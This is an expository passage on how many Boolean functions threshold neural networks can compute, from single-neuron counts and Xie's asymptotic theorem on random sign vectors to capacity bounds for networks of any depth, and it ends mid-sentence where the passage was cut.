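# The capacity of threshold neural networks: how many Boolean functions a fixed architecture can compute

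## What it means to count a network's functions

A threshold network is an artificial neural network whose neurons each multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results, and output 1 if the total is large enough and 0 if it is not. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced neurons of this type in the 1940s as a model of nerve cells, and much of today's deep learning uses smoother versions of them. Once the number of neurons and the connections between them are fixed, the weights alone determine what the network computes. Different weights can give different functions, and the network's capacity measures how many functions it can compute across all choices of weights.

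Mathematicians have been counting the functions a single neuron can compute since the 1960s, but treating the count as a capacity is more recent. In *On Neuronal Capacity* (2018), Baldi and Vershynin defined the capacity of a learning machine as the logarithm of the number of functions it can implement. Xie, in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026), credits them with first framing the question this way. Baldi and Vershynin then estimated the capacity of layered networks of any depth in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (2019).

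### Neurons, cubes and architectures

A threshold neuron with n inputs has n weights a1, ..., an and one further adjustable number, the bias b. Given the input x = (x1, ..., xn), it outputs 1 if

a1·x1 + ... + an·xn + b ≥ 0

and 0 otherwise. The points where the left-hand side equals zero form a hyperplane, which is a line when n = 2 and an ordinary plane when n = 3. The neuron outputs 1 on the hyperplane and on one side of it, and 0 on the other side. A threshold function on a given set of inputs is any function that a single threshold neuron can compute on that set.

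The most important inputs here are strings of n bits. The 2^n possible strings are the corners of a cube in n dimensions, so the set is called the Boolean cube. A Boolean function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every corner. Some papers use −1 and 1 for the input bits, which doesn't change the count because adjusting a neuron's weights and bias can compensate for any shift or rescaling of its inputs.

The architecture A(n1, n2, ..., nL) is a layered network with n1 inputs and nL outputs. Each neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer and nothing else. L counts the input layer, which computes nothing, so A(n, 1) is a single neuron and A(n, m, 1) is a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. Each layer of neurons maps one string of bits to another, and the network computes the composition of these maps.

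It is also useful to have a measure of size. The number of connections is

W = n1·n2 + n2·n3 + ... + n(L-1)·nL.

The total number of adjustable parameters is larger than W because every neuron also has a bias. Every neuron has at least one incoming connection, so the total is at most 2W, and in wide networks it is close to W.

### From infinitely many weights to finitely many functions

Weights are real numbers, so even one neuron has infinitely many possible settings, but these settings compute only finitely many functions on the Boolean cube. A network with n inputs and one output assigns one bit to each of the cube's 2^n corners, so varying its weights can produce at most 2^(2^n) different functions.

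A neuron with two inputs, both weights equal to 1, and a bias of −0.5 computes OR, which is 1 unless both inputs are 0. A neuron with weights 3 and 2 and a bias of −1.7 also computes OR. Changing the weights or bias tilts or shifts the hyperplane, but the function stays the same until the hyperplane passes a corner of the cube. If the inputs could be arbitrary real numbers, these two neurons would count as different, since they disagree at some points between the corners, and the number of functions would be infinite. The number is finite for any finite set of inputs.

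The capacity C(n1, ..., nL) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions that A(n1, ..., nL) computes on the whole Boolean cube. For a single neuron whose inputs come from a finite set S, the set capacity C(S) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of threshold functions on S. Set capacity is essential for analyzing deeper networks because neurons in a later layer receive only the bit strings that the earlier layers produce.

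The logarithm converts the number of functions into bits. If an architecture can compute N functions, telling a receiver which one to use takes log2 N bits. When N is not a power of two, this figure is an average. *A theory of capacity and sparse neural encoding* (2021) interprets log2 N precisely as the minimum average number of bits per function in a very long message whose functions are drawn at random, all equally likely.

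Baldi and Vershynin apply the same reading to learning. Training transfers information from the data to the weights and produces one of the N available functions. Someone who can only feed in bit strings and look at the outputs can't distinguish two weight settings that compute the same function. So training can store at most C bits in the network's behaviour, or C/W bits per weight on average. This bound holds even if the weights have unlimited precision. A single weight could then encode an unlimited amount of data in its digits, but nobody could recover that data from the network's outputs.

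Capacity is only an upper bound on what a network can store, and a particular training method may never find most of the functions counted. Capacity also doesn't identify those functions, so two architectures with equal capacity can compute quite different sets of them. Ideally, Baldi and Vershynin would have described the functions themselves. Such a description exists for purely linear networks, which have no thresholds and compute exactly the linear maps whose rank is at most the width of their narrowest layer. Nobody has a comparable description for threshold networks beyond a few simple cases, and counting their functions is more tractable.

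### The two-bit case

With two inputs, the cube is a square with four corners, and there are 2^4 = 16 Boolean functions. In the lecture slides *CS7015 (Deep Learning)*, Khapra lists all 16 and notes that a line can separate the 1s from the 0s for all but two. The exceptions are XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its negation, which is 1 when the inputs agree. Each has its 1s at diagonally opposite corners of the square.

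| Corners with output 1 | Boolean functions | Computable by one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 4 | 4 |
| Two, sharing an edge | 4 | 4 |
| Two, on a diagonal | 2 | 0 |
| Three | 4 | 4 |
| All four | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

Baldi and Vershynin (2018), in *Polynomial threshold functions, hyperplane arrangements, and random tensors*, count the 14 functions by drawing lines. A line can divide the four corners of a square in seven ways, including the case where all four are on the same side. Each division gives two functions, depending on which side gets the 1s.

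The two diagonal cases fail for an algebraic reason. Write s(x1, x2) for the neuron's weighted sum plus bias. Whatever the weights are,

s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0),

since both sides equal a1 + a2 + 2b. XOR would require both terms on the left to be negative and both terms on the right to be at least zero, which is impossible. Its negation would require the reverse, which is just as impossible. A single neuron therefore has capacity C(2, 1) = log2 14, about 3.81 bits.

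A hidden layer of two neurons removes the obstacle. *Breaking Through*, a chapter of a university course on neural networks, gives explicit weights for XOR:

- The first hidden neuron, h1, outputs 1 if x1 + x2 − 0.5 ≥ 0. This is OR.
- The second, h2, outputs 1 if −x1 − x2 + 1.5 ≥ 0. This is NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1.
- The output neuron outputs 1 if h1 + h2 − 1.5 ≥ 0, so it requires both hidden neurons to be on.

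| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden layer sends both of the inputs on which XOR is 1 to the same point, (1, 1), and a line can separate that point from the other two. For the negation of XOR, the output neuron can use −h1 − h2 + 1.5 instead. For each of the remaining 14 functions, h1 computes the function, and the output neuron copies h1 and gives h2 a weight of zero. So A(2, 2, 1) computes all 16 functions, the most that a network of any size with two inputs and one output can compute, and C(2, 2, 1) = 4.

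One hidden neuron would not have been enough, because the output neuron in A(2, 1, 1) receives a single bit, which it can only copy, negate or ignore. The negation of a threshold function on a finite set is also a threshold function, so the total stays at 14. The hidden layer here is the smallest example of a bottleneck, a layer narrower than every layer before it. A layer of p neurons can output at most 2^p different bit strings, and later layers cannot distinguish inputs that produce the same string.

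These small networks store few bits per connection. The single neuron has two connections and stores at most 1.9 bits per connection. A(2, 2, 1) has six connections and stores at most 0.67 bits per connection. Its nine parameters, including three biases, would occupy 288 bits of computer memory at 32 bits each, but its input-output behaviour can store at most four bits.

For larger n, a network with a wide enough hidden layer can still compute every Boolean function. Each corner of the cube gets one hidden neuron, with weights that make it output 1 at that corner and 0 at all others. The output neuron then takes the OR of the hidden neurons for the corners where the target function is 1. Hence A(n, 2^n, 1) has capacity 2^n, the maximum for one output. But with 30 inputs this construction needs more than a billion hidden neurons, and the harder question is what networks of more practical width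 can compute.

### Rules for comparing architectures

Three elementary rules, all from Baldi and Vershynin, do much of the work in the theory.

*Wider layers never reduce capacity.* If nk ≤ mk for every layer k, then C(n1, ..., nL) ≤ C(m1, ..., mL), because the wider network can give the connections from its extra inputs and neurons a weight of zero and imitate the narrower one. (Repeating a layer is harmless too, since the added neurons can simply copy.)

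*The capacities of neurons that share the same inputs add up.* For m neurons reading inputs from a set S, the total capacity is m·C(S), because each neuron's weights are chosen independently. For example, one neuron on two bits can compute 14 functions, so two neurons can compute 14·14 = 196 different maps. Their capacity is log₂ 196 ≈ 7.61 bits, twice that of one neuron.

*A composed network has at most the sum of the capacities of its parts.* If one cuts the network at a hidden layer k, then

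C(n1, ..., nk, ..., nL) ≤ C(n1, ..., nk) + C(nk, ..., nL),

because each function of the whole network is a function of the lower part followed by one of the upper part, and the number of such pairs is the product of the two counts.

Layer k must appear in both terms of this last rule. Baldi and Vershynin mistakenly print the second term as C(n(k+1), ..., nL), which leaves out the connections between layers k and k+1. For a network with layer widths n, n, n^1.5 and 1, cut after the second layer, the printed sum grows no faster than n³, but the capacity grows like n^3.5 according to their own general formula.

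Even in its correct form, the rule can be far from tight. For A(2, 2, 1), it gives 7.61 + 3.81 = 11.42 bits, while the true capacity is 4 bits. The hidden layer has 196 settings and the output neuron has 14, but the resulting 2,744 pairs produce only 16 functions. Many different hidden layers lead to the same function once the output neuron is applied. This makes lower bounds much harder to prove than upper bounds, since a lower bound requires showing both that the layers have many settings and that those settings lead to different functions.

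### The general formula

Capacity is easy to confuse with two other measures of what a network can learn, VC dimension and memory capacity. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the network can produce every possible labelling, so the network needs to do this for only one set of that size. *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations* (Vershynin, 2020) defines memory capacity as the largest K such that the network can fit every 0/1 labelling of any K points that meet a stated condition. Both measures concern labels on a limited number of points, whereas capacity counts functions on the whole cube.

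For capacity in this sense, Baldi and Vershynin proved a formula that covers all depths. Up to a constant factor,

C(n1, ..., nL) ≈ the sum, over k from 1 to L−1, of min(n1, ..., nk)·nk·n(k+1).

"Up to a constant factor" means that the ratio of the two sides stays between two fixed positive numbers, whatever the depth and widths. The upper number is 1 if every layer before the output has at least four neurons. The lower bound needs the mild condition that nj exceeds 18·log2(L·nk) for every layer j and every later layer k, so no layer can be extremely narrow compared with the layers after it.

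The product nk·n(k+1) is the number of connections between two neighbouring layers, so the formula counts about min(n1, ..., nk) bits per connection, where the minimum is the width of the narrowest layer up to that point. For a single neuron with n inputs, this gives n bits per weight, or n² in total. In A(1000, 300, 1000, 1), each connection into the first hidden layer adds 1,000 bits, and each later connection adds only 300, because the signals have already passed through a layer of 300 neurons. The first two pairs of layers have 300,000 connections each, but the first pair contributes 300 million bits and the second 90 million. The last pair has 1,000 connections and contributes 300,000 bits.

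## How many functions a single neuron can compute

The general formula puts the capacity of a single neuron with n inputs at n² bits, up to a constant factor. Mathematicians now have much more precise estimates of how many functions the neuron can compute, and in September 2026 Xie proved a formula for this number whose relative error vanishes as n grows. All of this work starts by fixing an input and asking which weights make the neuron output 1 on it, rather than fixing the weights and asking how the neuron sorts the inputs.

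### Inputs as hyperplanes

Each setting of a neuron's bias and n weights is a point (b, a1, ..., an) in a space of n+1 dimensions. For a fixed input x, the settings for which b + a1·x1 + ... + an·xn is zero form a hyperplane through the origin of this space. The neuron outputs 1 on x for settings on one side of the hyperplane and 0 for settings on the other.

A finite set S of inputs gives |S| hyperplanes, which cut the space of settings into regions. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, calls these regions chambers. Inside a region no weighted sum changes sign, so all its settings compute the same function on S. Any two regions lie on opposite sides of at least one hyperplane, so their functions differ on the corresponding input. Settings that lie exactly on a hyperplane add no new functions, because a tiny increase in the bias moves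 them into a region without changing any output. The number of threshold functions on S therefore equals the number of regions.

With two inputs, the four corners of the square give four planes in three dimensions:

b = 0, b + a1 = 0, b + a2 = 0, and b + a1 + a2 = 0.

Lowering the bias of the earlier OR neuron (weights 3 and 2, bias −1.7) to −2.5 crosses one of these planes, b + a2 = 0. The output on (0, 1) switches from 1 to 0, so the neuron now copies x1. Neighbouring regions always differ on a single input.

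### Counting the regions

Let K(m, d) be the largest number of regions into which m hyperplanes through the origin can cut a space of d dimensions. Suppose m−1 of them are already in place. The last hyperplane is itself a space of d−1 dimensions, and the others cut it into at most K(m−1, d−1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so

K(m, d) ≤ K(m−1, d) + K(m−1, d−1).

A single hyperplane makes two regions. In one dimension there are never more than two, since the only "hyperplane" through the origin is the origin itself. Write binom(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from m. These numbers obey the same kind of recurrence (it is the rule behind Pascal's triangle), and induction gives

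K(m, d) ≤ 2·[binom(m−1, 0) + binom(m−1, 1) + ... + binom(m−1, d−1)].

For a neuron, m = |S| and d = n+1. The number of threshold functions on S is therefore at most

2·[binom(|S|−1, 0) + binom(|S|−1, 1) + ... + binom(|S|−1, n)].

Irmatov (2020), in *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions*, credits the region bound to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli. Several authors rediscovered it for threshold functions in the early 1960s, and it is now usually called Cover's function-counting theorem, after Thomas Cover's 1965 paper.

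The bound is exact when the points of S are in general position, meaning that no n+1 of them lie on one hyperplane in n dimensions. The count then depends only on how many points there are. For up to n+1 points the sum equals 2^|S|, so the neuron can produce every labelling. For 2(n+1) points it equals half of all labellings, which is the source of Cover's rule of two points per weight. Points that are not in general position can give far fewer functions. If all of S lies on one line, there are only 2|S|, although subsets of the Boolean cube never give quite so few.

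To turn the bound into bits, Baldi and Vershynin use the fact that the binomial coefficients of N from k = 0 to n add up to at most (e·N/n)^n, where e ≈ 2.718. This gives

C(S) ≤ 1 + n·log2(e·|S|/n),

and for n ≥ 4 the right-hand side is at most n·log2|S|. On the whole cube |S| = 2^n, so a neuron has at most n² bits. With 30 inputs, a function on the cube assigns more than a billion output bits, yet 900 bits are enough to pick out any function that one neuron can compute. The simpler form n·log2|S| throws some precision away. Without that rounding, the bound for the cube is very close to n² − log2(n!) + 1, or about 793 bits when n = 30.

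### The bound against exact counts

Exact counts are known for up to nine inputs. The table lists them alongside the region bound. The counts come from *A000609 as a simple table* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

| Inputs n | Threshold functions on the cube | Region bound | Bound ÷ exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 104 | 128 | 1.23 |
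| 4 | 1,882 | 3,882 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 94,572 | 412,736 | 4.36 |
| 6 | 15,028,134 | 151,223,522 | 10.1 |
| 7 | 8,378,070,864 | 189,581,406,208 | 22.6 |
| 8 | 17,561,539,552,946 | about 8.20·10^14 | 46.7 |
| 9 | 144,130,531,453,121,108 | about 1.24·10^19 | 86.2 |

The bound is exact for two inputs because no three corners of a square lie on a line. For three or more inputs, the bound is too high because the corners of the cube are not in general position. In an ordinary cube, 12 planes pass through four corners each. Six of them contain a face, and the other six contain two diagonally opposite edges. Each plane reduces the number of regions by two, which gives 128 − 24 = 104.

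The gap is modest in bits. For nine inputs, the true capacity is about 57.0 bits and the region bound is about 63.4. But the ratio in the last column grows throughout the table, with no sign that it will fall back towards 1.

### A lower bound from opposite faces

Proving a lower bound requires a way to produce many functions that are certain to differ. Baldi and Vershynin describe a simple one that splits the cube into two opposite faces, xn = 0 and xn = 1. Each face is a copy of the cube with n−1 inputs.

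On the first face the weight aₙ has no effect, so the neuron acts as one with n−1 inputs and bias b. On the second face it has the same n−1 weights, but its bias is b + aₙ. Since aₙ is free, the neuron can have any bias on the second face, whatever its bias on the first.

Write T(n) for the number of threshold functions on the cube with n inputs. Choose one of the T(n−1) functions for the first face, and fix weights that compute it. If two corners of the second face have the same weighted sum, a slight change in the weights separates them without disturbing the function on the first face. Now raise the bias on the second face from very low to very high. Its 2^(n−1) corners switch from 0 to 1 one at a time, so the neuron passes through 2^(n−1) + 1 different functions there. Hence

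T(n) ≥ T(n−1)·(2^(n−1) + 1).

Adding the nth input raises the capacity by more than n−1 bits, so the capacity is at least 1 + 2 + ... + (n−1) = n(n−1)/2. The argument accounts for 4·3 = 12 of the 14 functions of two inputs, and 104·9 = 936 of the 1,882 functions of four inputs.

This argument misses so many functions because it uses only one set of weights for each function on the first face. Other weights that compute the same function there would often rank the corners of the second face in a different order, and so produce different functions on it.

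### From half of n² to all of it

The bounds of n(n−1)/2 and n² bits differ by about a factor of two. Xie traces how mathematicians closed the gap. In 1965 Saburo Muroga proved a lower bound of about 0.33·n² bits. In the same year Yajima and Ibaraki proved a lower bound of n(n−1)/2 + 8 bits for n ≥ 6, eight more than the argument from opposite faces gives. For six inputs their bound is 23 bits, and the true value is 23.8.

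The leading term moved in 1989, when Yuri Zuev showed that the capacity is at least

n² − 10n²/ln n + O(n·ln n).

Here O(n·ln n) stands for an error of at most a constant times n·ln n. Zuev's bound determines the coefficient of n², because the second term becomes negligible beside the first as n grows, though extremely slowly. The first two terms together exceed n²/2 only when ln n is greater than 20, or more than 485 million inputs. Zuev relied on a theorem by Andrew Odlyzko about the subspaces that random vectors of −1s and 1s span, and these random vectors have been the main tool ever since.

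In 1995 Jeff Kahn, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi improved the lower bound to n² − n·log2 n − O(n). The upper bound has the same first two terms, because log2(n!) is n·log2 n minus about 1.44n. The remaining gap of O(n) bits, which is an exponential factor in the number of functions, was not closed for three decades.

### Xie's theorem

Xie proved that

T(n) = 2·binom(2^n − 1, n)·(1 + O(n^−99)).

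In bits, the capacity of a single neuron is

C(n, 1) = n² − log2(n!) + 1 + O(n^−99).

The number 99 has no special meaning. The same proof works for any fixed power of n, with a different constant in the error.

Half of the theorem follows from the region bound. In the sum for the cube, the last term, binom(2^n − 1, n), is roughly 2^n/n times the one before it, and the earlier terms shrink just as fast, so the whole sum is almost equal to its last term.

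For the lower bound, Xie counts points where hyperplanes cross. Reversing the signs of all the weights and the bias maps each region to an opposite one, so Xie needs to count only one region from each pair. To do this, Xie fixes one corner of the cube and keeps only the settings for which its weighted sum equals 1. These settings form an n-dimensional slice that meets exactly one region of each pair. The hyperplanes of the other 2^n − 1 corners cut this slice into pieces.

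Any n of those hyperplanes usually meet in a single point of the slice, and the slice has at least as many pieces as it has such points. This is because, if we choose an "up" direction in which no two of these points have the same height, each point is the lowest point of at least one piece, and no piece has two lowest points. If every choice of n hyperplanes met in a different point, there would be at least binom(2^n − 1, n) pieces, and twice this number would match the upper bound.

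Different choices can lead to the same point only if some further hyperplane passes through it. The hyperplane of a corner x passes through the point exactly when the vector (1, x) is a linear combination of the n vectors of the chosen corners. If the input bits are −1 and 1, all these vectors are sign vectors, meaning that every coordinate is −1 or 1. The count therefore depends on whether n random sign vectors in n+1 dimensions usually span any sign vectors besides themselves and their negatives.

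Xie proved that, with probability at least 1 − C·n^−99 for some constant C, n−1 random sign vectors in n dimensions are linearly independent and their span contains no further sign vectors. By contrast, n random sign vectors almost always span the whole space, which includes all 2^n sign vectors. Odlyzko had proved the result for up to about n − 10n/log n vectors, and Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi for up to n minus a constant. Extending it to n−1 vectors makes the count of threshold functions sharp.

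### How the proof works

Suppose that the span of n−1 random sign vectors v1, ..., v(n−1) does contain another sign vector v. Then some combination of all n vectors with whole-number coefficients equals zero:

a1·v1 + ... + a(n−1)·v(n−1) + an·v = 0,

where an is not zero and the coefficients have no common factor. Xie shows that this is unlikely in three steps.

1. *Most coefficients must be enormous.* In each of the n coordinates, the relation says that a sum of the form ±a1 ± a2 ± ... ± an equals zero. For fixed coefficients and random signs, the probability of this is some number p, and all n coordinates must satisfy it at once, which has probability p^n. Xie adds up these probabilities over the possible lists of coefficients. Outside an event of exponentially small probability, more than half of the coefficients are larger than e^(hn) in absolute value, for some fixed h > 0.
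2. *An enormous coefficient requires an enormous common divisor.* If v is treated as one more random column, no column is special, so the last coefficient is large at least half of the time. That coefficient must divide a number Δ, which depends only on the original n−1 vectors. To find Δ, write the vectors as the columns of a matrix, delete each row in turn, and take the greatest common divisor of the n resulting determinants. Then divide by 2^(n−2), a factor that every such determinant of signs contains. The probability of an extra sign vector is at most twice the probability that Δ exceeds e^(hn), plus an exponentially small term.
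3. *The common divisor is usually small.* Δ is also the size of a finite group (a "cokernel") built from a random matrix of 0s and 1s with n−2 rows and n−1 columns. Xie bounds its prime factors in three ranges. Primes up to a fixed power of n can divide Δ, but together they rarely contribute an exponentially large factor. A prime p in the middle range divides it with probability of at most about 1/p², so it is unlikely that any of them do. For exponentially large primes Xie transfers the problem to a single, much smaller prime, where the possibilities are few enough to count.

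The first step builds on work by Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi, and the third on more recent work by Kenneth Maples, Hoi Nguyen and Melanie Matchett Wood on random integer matrices. A shorter version of the third step gives an error of about 1/n instead of n^−99, but this is still enough to prove that the formula is asymptotically correct.

### When the formula becomes accurate

For nine inputs, 2·binom(511, 9) is about 1.2·10^19, which is 85 times the exact count of 1.44·10^17. The overestimate grows over the range where exact counts exist, from a factor of 1.5 at four inputs to 9 at six and 45 at eight. The theorem only describes what happens as n tends to infinity, so these errors don't contradict it.

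A conjecture by Gil Kalai, Nati Linial and Odlyzko indicates how large n has to be. It predicts that r random sign vectors in n dimensions, with r at most n−1, span an additional sign vector with probability close to

4·binom(r, 3)·(3/4)^n.

The idea is that the most likely coincidences involve only three vectors. Ignoring overall negation, there are four ways to add or subtract three sign vectors. For each way, a given coordinate of the result is −1 or 1 unless the three signs being added all agree, so it is a valid sign with probability 3/4. All n coordinates are valid with probability (3/4)^n. The expression is therefore the average number of three-vector combinations that produce a sign vector, and it approximates a probability only when it is well below 1.

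The proof for a neuron with n inputs uses n vectors in n+1 dimensions. The expression then has the following values:

| Inputs n | Expected three-vector coincidences |
|---|---|
| 9 | 18.9 |
| 20 | 10.8 |
| 30 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 0.30 |
| 46 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.03 |

For nine inputs, a typical choice of nine hyperplanes involves about 19 coincidences, so almost none of the crossing points are distinct in the way the proof requires. The number of coincidences peaks at about 21 for 11 and 12 inputs, then falls slowly because the growth of binom(n, 3) partly offsets the decay of (3/4)^n. If the conjectured probability is accurate at these sizes, the argument guarantees an error below 10% only for about 46 or more inputs.

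The actual error should be somewhat smaller. A typical coincidence consists of four corners that form a rectangle, the same relation that prevents a neuron from computing XOR. It merges four crossing points into one, but the merged point still accounts for three regions, so only one region in four disappears. Dividing the table's figures by four suggests that the formula is about 7% too high at 40 inputs and still far off at 30.

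### Singular matrices, an earlier claim and proofs by language models

The same methods also estimate the probability that r random sign vectors are linearly dependent. The simplest form of dependence is two vectors being equal or opposite, which has probability about 2·binom(r, 2)/2^n. Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi had shown that the total probability of dependence is also about this value when r is at most n minus a constant, and conjectured that this holds up to r = n−1. Xie proved the conjecture, with an exponentially smaller error term.

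The remaining case, r = n, is the famous problem of finding the probability that a square matrix of random signs is singular, meaning that its determinant is zero. Komlós proved in the 1960s that this probability tends to zero, and in 2018 Konstantin Tikhomirov showed that it shrinks like (1/2)^n, up to factors that grow more slowly than any exponential. *Sharp singularity asymptotics for discrete random matrices* (Hu, Song and Wu, 2026), which appeared in the same month as Xie's paper, proved the exact asymptotic formula (2 + o(1))·n²/2^n, where o(1) is a term that tends to zero. This is about twice the value for n−1 vectors, because in a square matrix two equal or opposite rows make the determinant zero, just as two such columns do.

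Irmatov had announced both formulas, for the number of threshold functions and for singular matrices, in 2020. Like Xie, Irmatov derived a lower bound for the count from a statement about random sign matrices, but used topology and a new function defined on finite sets of points. Other mathematicians did not accept the proof. In *Singularity of discrete random matrices*, Jain, Sah and Sawhney (2020) reported that experts had told them of unresolved issues, including one with the preprint's Theorem 3, and that Irmatov knew of these issues. They added that a slight modification of the argument would seem to give "impossibly good error terms".

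The preprint's error term for the number of threshold functions also looks too small. Irmatov's lower bound is below the estimate 2·binom(2^n − 1, n) by a fraction of only about n²/2^n. The rectangles alone should put the true count below that estimate by a fraction of about binom(n, 3)·(3/4)^(n+1), which is far larger when n is large.

Irmatov did not withdraw the claim. *On linear-combinatorial problems associated with subspaces spanned by {±1}-vectors* (Irmatov, 2024) cites a version of the work in the *Doklady* of the Russian Academy of Sciences. According to Xie, this second preprint also claims the full Kalai–Linial–Odlyzko conjecture, including the failure probability above. Xie considers several issues in it unresolved and does not see how either preprint's argument leads to its result. Irmatov's two formulas of 2020 turned out to be correct, but their accepted proofs are those of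 Xie and of Hu and colleagues, and the precise failure probability remains a conjecture.

Xie also notes that large language models can now prove results of this kind, and links to two ChatGPT conversations. One contains a proof of the formula for T(n), but with an error term that tends to zero at an unspecified rate in place of n^−99. The other contains a proof of the theorem on linear dependence.

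### Stored memories and telling examples

Xie's theorem about spans has a direct consequence for associative memory, in which a network stores patterns and recovers them from similar inputs. John Hopfield described such a network of threshold neurons in 1982. In a later variant, the projection rule, the network stores r patterns of n signs each. It responds to an input x by projecting x onto the span of the stored patterns and taking the sign of each coordinate. Ido Kanter and Haim Sompolinsky analysed this rule with an energy function that is lowest exactly at the sign vectors in that span.

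Any other sign vector in the span is therefore a false memory with the same minimal energy as the real ones. For random patterns, Xie's theorem implies that up to n−1 memories almost surely create no false ones apart from their own negatives. With n memories, almost surely every pattern has minimal energy, so the energy function no longer distinguishes stored patterns from others. This result concerns only the lowest-energy states and doesn't determine how damaged an input can be and still lead back to the right memory.

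A second consequence concerns teaching a threshold function by example. The function's specification number is the smallest number of inputs whose outputs identify it to someone who knows only that it is a threshold function.

Anthony proves that the number of examples needed to identify a threshold function equals the number of walls of its region. The threshold function across each wall differs on just one input, so the examples must include that input. The walls together enclose the region, so these inputs are enough. With two input variables, the 14 threshold functions correspond to the corners of a rhombic dodecahedron, whose 24 edges join the functions that differ on one input. Each edge meets two corners, so on average a function has 48/14, or about 3.4, neighbours, and identifying it takes that many examples.

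Some functions take many more examples to specify than others. The constant function 0 needs all 2^n, because changing its output at any one corner gives another threshold function. But Anthony shows that the average number needed is between n+1 and 2n. With 30 inputs, the average is at most 60 examples, out of more than a billion corners.

Anthony then asked whether the average divided by n+1 approaches a limit. This ratio rises from exactly computed values of 1.14 for two inputs to 1.39 for nine, but Anthony warned against extrapolating from them. Xie proved that the limit is 2. For large n, the average is at least 2n − C·n^−98, where C is a constant, which is almost exactly what hyperplanes in general position would give. For nine inputs, the average is 13.9, compared with 2n = 18.

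## The upper bound for networks of any depth

The count for a single neuron extends to networks, except that neurons beyond the first hidden layer don't receive the whole Boolean cube as input. Counting the bit strings they do receive gives an upper bound on the capacity of any layered network.

### How many patterns reach a layer

With all the weights and biases in A(n1, ..., nL) fixed, layer k turns each input into a string of nk bits, called a pattern. Inputs that share a pattern at one layer share a pattern at every later layer, so the number of distinct patterns can't increase from one layer to the next. Layer k can therefore produce at most 2^min(n1, ..., nk) distinct patterns.

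A neuron in layer k+1 computes a threshold function on this set of patterns. Region counting limits its set capacity C(S) to n·log2|S| bits when it has n ≥ 4 inputs. Here the neuron has nk inputs, so it adds at most

min(n1, ..., nk)·nk bits.

For example, a neuron with 100 inputs can have a capacity of up to 10,000 bits if it receives the full cube. If an earlier layer has only ten neurons, the neuron receives at most 1,024 patterns, and its capacity is at most 1,000 bits.

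### Adding up the neurons

Which patterns reach a layer depends on the weights before it, so we have to count the layers in order. The n2 neurons of the first hidden layer read the inputs directly and can compute at most 2^(n1²·n2) different maps. Choosing one of these maps fixes the patterns that the next layer receives. On those patterns, its n3 neurons can compute at most 2^(min(n1, n2)·n2·n3) different maps. This limit holds whatever the first hidden layer does, so the two numbers multiply. Continuing to the output and taking logarithms gives

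C(n1, ..., nL) ≤ the sum, over k from 1 to L−1, of min(n1, ..., nk)·nk·n(k+1).

This bound is the upper half of the general formula. Baldi and Vershynin prove it with a constant of 1 when every layer before the output has at least four neurons. With narrower layers, the bound can fail at that constant. For example, the network A(1, 1) has one connection, so the formula gives one bit, but the network computes all four functions of a single bit and has a capacity of two bits. To cover such cases, Baldi and Vershynin make every layer except the output four times as wide, which cannot reduce the capacity and multiplies the bound by at most 64.

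In A(100, 100, 100, 1), no layer before the output is narrower than the input, so each of the 20,100 connections contributes 100 bits. The total is 2,010,000 bits. Cutting the first hidden layer to ten neurons gives A(100, 10, 100, 1):

| Connections into | Number | Patterns received, at most | Bits per connection | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1,000 | 2^100 | 100 | 100,000 |
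| Second hidden layer | 1,000 | 2^10 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Output neuron | 100 | 2^10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,100 | | about 53 on average | 111,000 |

The bottleneck removes 18,000 connections, and it also lowers the contribution of the 1,100 connections after it from 100 bits each to ten.

A cruder bound adds up the capacity each neuron would have on a full cube, taken as n² bits for a neuron with n inputs. For A(100, 10, 100, 1), this gives 120,000 bits, not much more than 111,000. The neurons directly after the bottleneck have only ten inputs, so the cruder bound already accounts for most of the bottleneck's effect. With one more hidden layer of 100 neurons, A(100, 10, 100, 100, 1), the cruder bound rises to 1,120,000 bits, but the bound that tracks patterns rises only to 211,000.

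The input layer limits later neurons in the same way, as Baldi and Vershynin had already pointed out for one hidden layer in *On Neuronal Capacity* (2018). In A(100, 10000, 1), the output neuron has 10,000 inputs. If all 2^10000 binary patterns could reach it, its capacity could be 100 million bits, as much as that of the whole hidden layer. But the network has only 2^100 possible input vectors, so at most 2^100 patterns reach the output neuron, and it adds at most one million bits to the network's capacity.

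Even the better bound can be loose when a bottleneck is very narrow. In A(100, 10, 100, 1), everything after the ten-neuron layer computes a single Boolean function of ten bits. There are 2^1024 such functions, so this part of the network adds at most 1,024 bits, compared with 11,000 in the table. Using the unrounded region bound for the first hidden layer as well (about 9,476 bits per neuron) lowers the bound for the whole network to about 95,800 bits. The general formula's lower bound doesn't apply here because this network doesn't meet the formula's condition on narrow layers.

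The same argument works when the inputs come from a smaller set S, which may contain arbitrary real vectors. The number log2|S| then replaces n1 inside the minimum. If A(100, 100, 100, 1) receives only 2^20 different inputs (about a million), each connection contributes at most 20 bits, and the network can compute at most 2^402,000 different functions on those inputs.

### Earlier bounds

Neuron-by-neuron counting is older than the idea of a bottleneck term. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, wanted to know how many training examples a network needs before success on them carries over to new ones. For this they bounded the number of ways a network can label m inputs. They put the neurons in an order in which each one reads only the inputs and earlier neurons. The first neuron can label the m inputs in a limited number of ways. Each choice fixes what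 the second neuron receives for every input, the second neuron then has a limited number of choices of its own, and so on. For a network with N neurons and P parameters, counting both weights and biases, the product is less than

(N·e·m/P)^P, provided that m > P.

Setting m = 2^n1 covers the whole Boolean cube and gives a capacity of less than

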